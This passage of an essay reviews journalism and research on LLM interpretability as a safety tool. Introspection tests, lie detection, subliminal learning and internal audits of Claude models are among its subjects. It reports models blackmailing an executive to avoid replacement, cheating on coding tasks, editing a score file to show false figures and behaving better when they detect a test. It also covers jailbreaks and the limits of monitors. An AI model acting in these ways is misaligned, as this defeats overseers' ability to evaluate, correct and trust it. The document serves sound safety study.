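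Perrigo and Kahn also made mistakes. Perrigo wrote that the tool let researchers watch Claude's neurons, features and circuits "in perfect HD", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's admission, quoted later in his article, that the method captures only a fraction of the computation. Kahn wrote that Claude invents its reasoning on easier questions, but Anthropic's example was a harder one, the cosine of a large number, where Claude reported doing a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. He may have confused this with the addition example, in which Claude misdescribed how it did an easy sum.

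Neither reporter mentioned the estimate of a quarter of prompts or described the addition example, so Béchard's one specific finding was new to readers of the other two articles. It also suited his subject better than the rhymes did. He could have added that the evidence was one traced sum in an earlier model, but he did convey how hard the work was. Batson had predicted in Fortune that within a year or two researchers would know more about how models think than about how people do. A few months later, Lindsey told Béchard that it was hard to make a causal flowchart even for why a model knows that 2 + 3 = 5.

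### Testing whether Claude was "making stuff up"

Lindsey guessed that Claude was probably "making stuff up" when it described its conscious experience, but he added that this was "starting to be a thing we can test". He published a test in October 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

A researcher has to know a model's internal state to check its report about that state, so Lindsey put a known concept into the model himself. He asked a model to talk about a word such as "bread", recorded its activations just before it answered, and subtracted the average for other words. If "bread" gave (3, 1) and the average was (1, 2), the difference, (2, −1), would represent bread. He then added double the bread pattern, (4, −2), to the model's activations while telling it that he might inject a thought into its mind and asking whether it detected one.

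An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injection and identified the concept before the concept appeared in its text. Otherwise, a model that had just written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own words that something was wrong, as any reader could.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials with the injection at the best layer and strength. The publicly released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The 20% success rate is more meaningful because false alarms were so rare.

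Lindsey also tested more mundane explanations. An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes, so he repeated the injections with unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the number of yes answers didn't rise. An injection might also make a model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and to claim to detect a thought as a pretext for doing so. He changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept, and Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections.

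The result was much weaker without the explanation about injected thoughts. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. That question is closer to the ones Béchard asked Claude at night.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If he had injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, it was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it invented a reason for having thought of it. The model was consulting a trace of its earlier state but also making things up. He warned that other details, such as its description of an injected thought as "overly intense", might be invented too.

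Ben Brubaker wrote in Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) that the experiment "looked a lot like introspection". He also pointed out that researchers disagree even about human introspection, which some think is closely related to consciousness and others think is an elaborate illusion.

Later experiments measured whether models noticed an injection separately from whether they could identify the concept. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald of the University of Texas at Austin injected 821 concepts into two models whose parameters anyone can download. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of the injections and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, again with no false alarms. These figures are not directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because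 his models also had to name the concept.

Naming the injected concept turned out to be less impressive than noticing the injection. A model tends to mention an injected concept whatever the question, so a correct name may be a side effect of the injection. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the models often made up the concept's identity. Noticing is harder to explain as a side effect, since a pattern for bread has no obvious connection with the idea of being tampered with.

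A model's denials can be as unreliable as its claims. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) studied a smaller Qwen model that almost always denied that a concept had been injected, although its middle layers contained a clear signal that it had detected the injection, which faded in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI might work, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model's answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts had been injected, up from 0.61 bits to 1.05. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would carry 3.17 bits, so the answers still gave only limited information about the concept.

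None of these experiments measures consciousness. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found a set of internal representations that models can report and use in reasoning, but explicitly took no position on subjective experience.

The evidence for introspection is still disputed. Derek Shiller of Eleos AI, a group that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, repeated the main experiments on a wide range of models. In December, Shiller (2026) called the results "fairly messy" in *LLM Introspection* and argued that other factors could account for much of what looks like introspection. Outside researchers can't run these tests on the most promising models because the companies keep the parameters private. Shiller thinks it is now up to researchers with access to show that their models are different.

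## Did it present interpretability as a safety tool, and has that held up?

### Understanding and openness

In Musser's 2023 feature, Ellie Pavlick of Brown University told Scientific American that trying to make LLMs safer without understanding how they work seemed "a ridiculous thing to ask ourselves to do". Taken literally, this is too strong, because companies had already trained chatbots to refuse many dangerous requests without knowing how a network represents danger. But Musser also described "jailbreak" prompts, which get round a chatbot's restrictions, typically by telling it to pretend that it has none. Like the Humvee that swerved at a bridge, even trained chatbots could still fail in situations nobody had tested.

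Musser ended the article by quoting Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who said that "transparency about these models is the most important thing to ensure safety". She meant transparency from companies such as OpenAI, which had not disclosed how it designed and trained GPT-4. She thought such secrecy made it harder to study AI's effects on society. Publishing those details would have addressed her concern but not Pavlick's.

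### Zou's lie detector

Hutson's 2024 article described a safety tool. Andy Zou and his colleagues told an LLM several times to lie or to tell the truth, and measured how its activations differed. This gave them a pattern for truthfulness that they could look for when the model answered a new question.

In a simplified version with only two neurons, the activations might average (2, 1) when the model tells the truth and (1, 3) when it lies. The difference, (1, −2), is the truthfulness pattern. To score an answer, the researchers multiply each activation by the matching number in the pattern and add the results. A typical truth scores 2 − 2 = 0 and a typical lie scores 1 − 6 = −5, so they might count any score above −2.5 as truthful. A new answer with activations (1.8, 1.2) scores −0.6 and counts as truthful.

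The detector was more than 90% accurate on what Hutson called a simple task. Zou said such a system could detect dishonesty in real time, but he wanted its accuracy to improve first. Accuracy of 90% could be too low if lies are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 10 of which are lies, and a detector classifies 90% of the lies and 90% of the truths correctly. It catches 9 lies but also flags 999 honest answers, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its warnings are correct.

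Another problem is that Zou's team had to tell the model to lie to produce the examples. The pattern might partly reflect obedience to that instruction, and a model that deceived people unprompted might not show it.

The researchers then added the pattern to the model's activations, which made its answers more honest. They could also make the model more or less power-seeking, harmless or gender-biased. These experiments are better evidence that the patterns affect behaviour than the accuracy figure is, though Hutson didn't say how large the effects were.

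### Should companies have to explain their models?

Hutson wrote of a "developing consensus" that companies should at least try to explain their models and that regulations should enforce this. The EU's AI Act requires explainability for high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement or to decide who gets a job or a university place. Sandra Wachter told him that LLMs weren't in this category and might escape the requirement except in some specific uses. David Bau objected to OpenAI's secrecy, which the company defends on safety grounds, and said somebody had to be responsible for "either doing the science or enabling the science".

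The Act as adopted in 2024 also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include LLMs. Developers must document these models, publish a summary of the training data, and test the most powerful models for serious risks. They don't have to explain how a model computes its answers, so Wachter's warning was sound. But Hutson's article doesn't mention these rules, and readers might have concluded that the Act barely touched LLMs.

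Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a different view in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He opposed requiring companies to examine their models' internals, because the practice was so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should specify. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Amodei runs a company that a stricter law would bind, but Hutson's survey supports him on the practical point. None of the methods in it could have produced a full explanation of a commercial model, and if a law had accepted the model's own explanation, companies could have submitted the kind of invented reasoning that Bowman had found.

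### Owls and numbers

Hasson's 2025 news item on subliminal learning is about a safety problem that comes from not understanding networks. Researchers gave a "teacher" model a fondness for owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They trained a "student" model on the numbers, and when they asked for its favorite animal, it was more likely to choose the owl. Hasson wrote that the researchers had fine-tuned the teacher, or given it extra training. According to *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), they had instead prompted this teacher to love owls, though they fine-tuned others.

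The same thing happened with a teacher that gave malicious answers. Its students became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

Hasson explained the effect with pushpins joined by strings, where pulling one string moves the others. The same thing can happen in a network with two parameters, p and q. Suppose its score for a certain number sequence is p + q, its score for "owl" is q, and both parameters start at 1 in the teacher and the student. The teacher's q rises to 1.4, which raises its number score from 2 to 2.4. Training the student to match that number score moves both of its parameters equally, to 1.2. Its owl score therefore rises from 1 to 1.2, although the training data contained only numbers. If the student's owl score had depended on another parameter, it wouldn't have changed.

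That is roughly why, as Hasson reported, the teacher and student must share a base model. Numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students with the same base but not students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues also proved that one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher if both started from the same parameters. The theorem covers only that single step, so it doesn't guarantee that a student will acquire a particular trait, such as a love of owls, after thousands of steps.

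Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the researchers had not removed every meaningful reference to the teacher's traits. Cloud replied that even the model that produced the numbers couldn't identify which ones came with a trait. The failure with Qwen is stronger evidence against Hickok's explanation, since a different model should also have been able to learn from an ordinary hidden reference to owls.

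The experiments show that people can inspect training data carefully and still not know what a model will learn from it. The researchers compared the students' answers and did not need to identify any computation inside them, so these are not interpretability results. Cloud told Hasson that the subject wasn't necessarily a reason for public concern, but that the way companies train AI "makes no guarantees about what it will do in novel contexts". Cloud and colleagues also called for safety tests that go deeper than behaviour, which Hasson's short item didn't mention.

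### Auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only because it is being tested. This became a practical problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic and two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, all found the model was better than earlier ones at recognising tests and seemed to behave better when it recognised one.

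Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, describes 100 invented scenarios that tempted Claude to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of payments it had received. Claude did nothing wrong in any of them, but more than 80% of the time it said that the situation looked like a test.

To look for an explanation inside the model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of Claude from partway through its later training, then used it to compare an early version with the final one. A feature for fake or suspicious content had become more active than any other on the tempting scenarios, while the features had hardly changed on ordinary documents.

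They then suppressed this feature and nine others related to fiction, simulation or AI safety. They also suppressed four patterns built much as Zou built his. They made one, for example, by subtracting Claude's activations on a sentence about having a conversation from its activations on one about undergoing testing.

Suppressing some of these patterns raised the rate of misconduct from zero to as much as 8 or 9%, though most had a smaller effect or none. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features caused no misconduct, so general damage to the network doesn't explain the result. In a separate automated audit, Claude refused to train a system on user data marked "Do Not Use". Suppressing the fake-content feature led it to use the data and write that it was violating the policy.

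This is a success for internal analysis. The ordinary test had given Claude a perfect score, and the researchers showed that the score depended partly on Claude recognising the test. Even with the patterns suppressed, Claude did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. But that comparison is reassuring only if the suppression removed most of Claude's awareness of being tested. Claude mentioned tests less often, but it may still have recognised them.

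The features would also have been poor at warning of bad behaviour. The researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version without suppressing anything. Among responses that didn't mention a test, four of the features only weakly distinguished good behaviour from bad. The researchers also didn't know how the effect worked. They pointed out that Claude need not have been hiding bad intentions, since recognising a test might remind it of its principles. They still recommended that internal audits become a standard part of safety testing before release.

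### Desperation and the J-space

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, published in April 2026, reports another study of Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had Claude write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then extracted a pattern of activations for each emotion. They tested some of the patterns on an early version of the model, in a scenario where it learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. It blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Amplifying the "desperate" pattern raised the rate, and amplifying the "calm" pattern lowered it.

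Amplifying "desperate" also made Claude cheat more on programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. In some cases its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so a person reading it would have had no warning. Anthropic suggested, as a potential application, that companies could monitor such patterns for early signs of trouble. Using them to control behaviour could be difficult. Moderately amplifying anger increased blackmail, but at high levels the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

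In their July 2026 paper, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, a less compute-intensive way to read a model's activations. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the activation pattern that, on average across many texts, makes the model more likely to write that word immediately or later. Applying the lens at any point in a text gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to write, even if it never writes them. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that a few of these patterns can describe.

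The researchers applied the lens to the released Sonnet 4.5 as it read a version of the blackmail scenario. Before Claude had written anything, the lists included "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". Claude attempted no blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "simulation", it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds. They reached much the same conclusion as the system card using a different tool, though the company and the model were the same.

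Anthropic also publicised an example from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's task was to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file containing the score instead. As it wrote the false figures, "manipulation" appeared in the lens's list. But an auditor could have found the cheating by reading the edited file, so the lens mainly added evidence about intent.

The lens revealed more about a model whose training had led it to cheat at programming. When researchers asked the model for a program to check credit-card numbers, which gave it no obvious reason to cheat, the lens's list included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". A comparison model's list contained nothing suspicious. The lens showed no such signs on prompts unrelated to programming.

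These lists would be hard to turn into an automatic alarm. "Fake" appeared when Claude recognised a staged scenario, when it correctly suspected that search results were an attempt to manipulate it, and when it invented a software bug. An alarm triggered by that word could not distinguish a model that had noticed an attack from one that was committing fraud.

The lens can also miss things, and Gurnee and colleagues declined to claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough. A model might not use the J-space at all for a well-practised bad behaviour, just as it mostly doesn't for writing grammatical sentences. The lens might also miss the central idea of a plan if no single word names it.

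Their results on changing behaviour were more impressive. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles, but not on how to behave in the task itself. In a test where Claude had to report on work that included a fabricated bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 meant presenting the fabrication as real. Removing the patterns for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so those patterns accounted for most of the improvement. Training produced these patterns, whereas Zou had to add his while the model answered.

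### When simpler methods worked better

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether sparse autoencoders were better than simpler tools at detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks. They chose this task because companies need it done. They trained their detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others, using a version of Google's Gemma 2 model.

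An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector based on a single feature from the autoencoder couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones. Extra training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded useful information.

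The autoencoder did help the team notice flaws in their data, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless requests. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could do this kind of checking about as well. DeepMind's team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The 2025 review of open problems by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that interpretability research had many problems to solve before it could deliver many of its practical benefits.

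A later result suggests why the features performed badly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but this kind of test is valuable because nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against.

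Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what DeepMind's experiment showed. He argued that a detector using a few features might do no better than a probe even if the autoencoder had described the model perfectly. He also didn't count a probe as interpretability when researchers use it only to sort requests and don't study the pattern it has found. In his view, interpretability is less necessary than people had thought for tasks that such a probe can do well.

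The label matters less for the claim in Hutson's article. Zou's detector works much like a linear probe, and the DeepMind result is good evidence that a company can cheaply measure something useful inside a model. The result counts against the more ambitious hope that a large dictionary of features would be the best tool for every job. Smith and colleagues still expected such dictionaries to help investigate mysterious behaviour, and Anthropic used one for that purpose on Sonnet 4.5.

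### Anthropic's interest in the results

Amodei said interpretability was in a race with AI itself. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how they worked. He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, although he expected that developing a dependable scan for very advanced models would take five to ten years.

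The Sonnet 4.5 audit doesn't show how close Anthropic is to that goal, because the researchers can't tell from finding one problem how many others they missed. A fairer test is to plant a problem and see who finds it. Amodei reported an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability. Marks later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well in a similar auditing exercise.

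The strongest favourable evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models. Anthropic also decides whether those models are safe enough to release, and Amodei wrote that the company would try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage". It has published findings that reflect badly on its products, which is some reason to trust it. It also released code for the Jacobian lens, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the results on a model with public parameters, which checks the method but not the results for Claude.

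Musser told readers that Anthropic had been "very open", and neither he nor Hutson nor Hasson mentioned that the company might profit from interpretability. In Hutson's article, the praise for Anthropic's 2023 dictionary-learning paper came from Peter Hase and Chris Olah, who both worked at Anthropic, and the reservation came from Zou, who worked elsewhere. Hutson gave all their affiliations, so a careful reader could have noticed the pattern.

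Hutson and Hasson were better at reporting the limits of particular experiments, such as the simplicity of Zou's task and the need for closely related models in subliminal learning. Hutson wrote before DeepMind published its comparison, but he could still have asked whether a simpler method would have worked as well as the ones he described.
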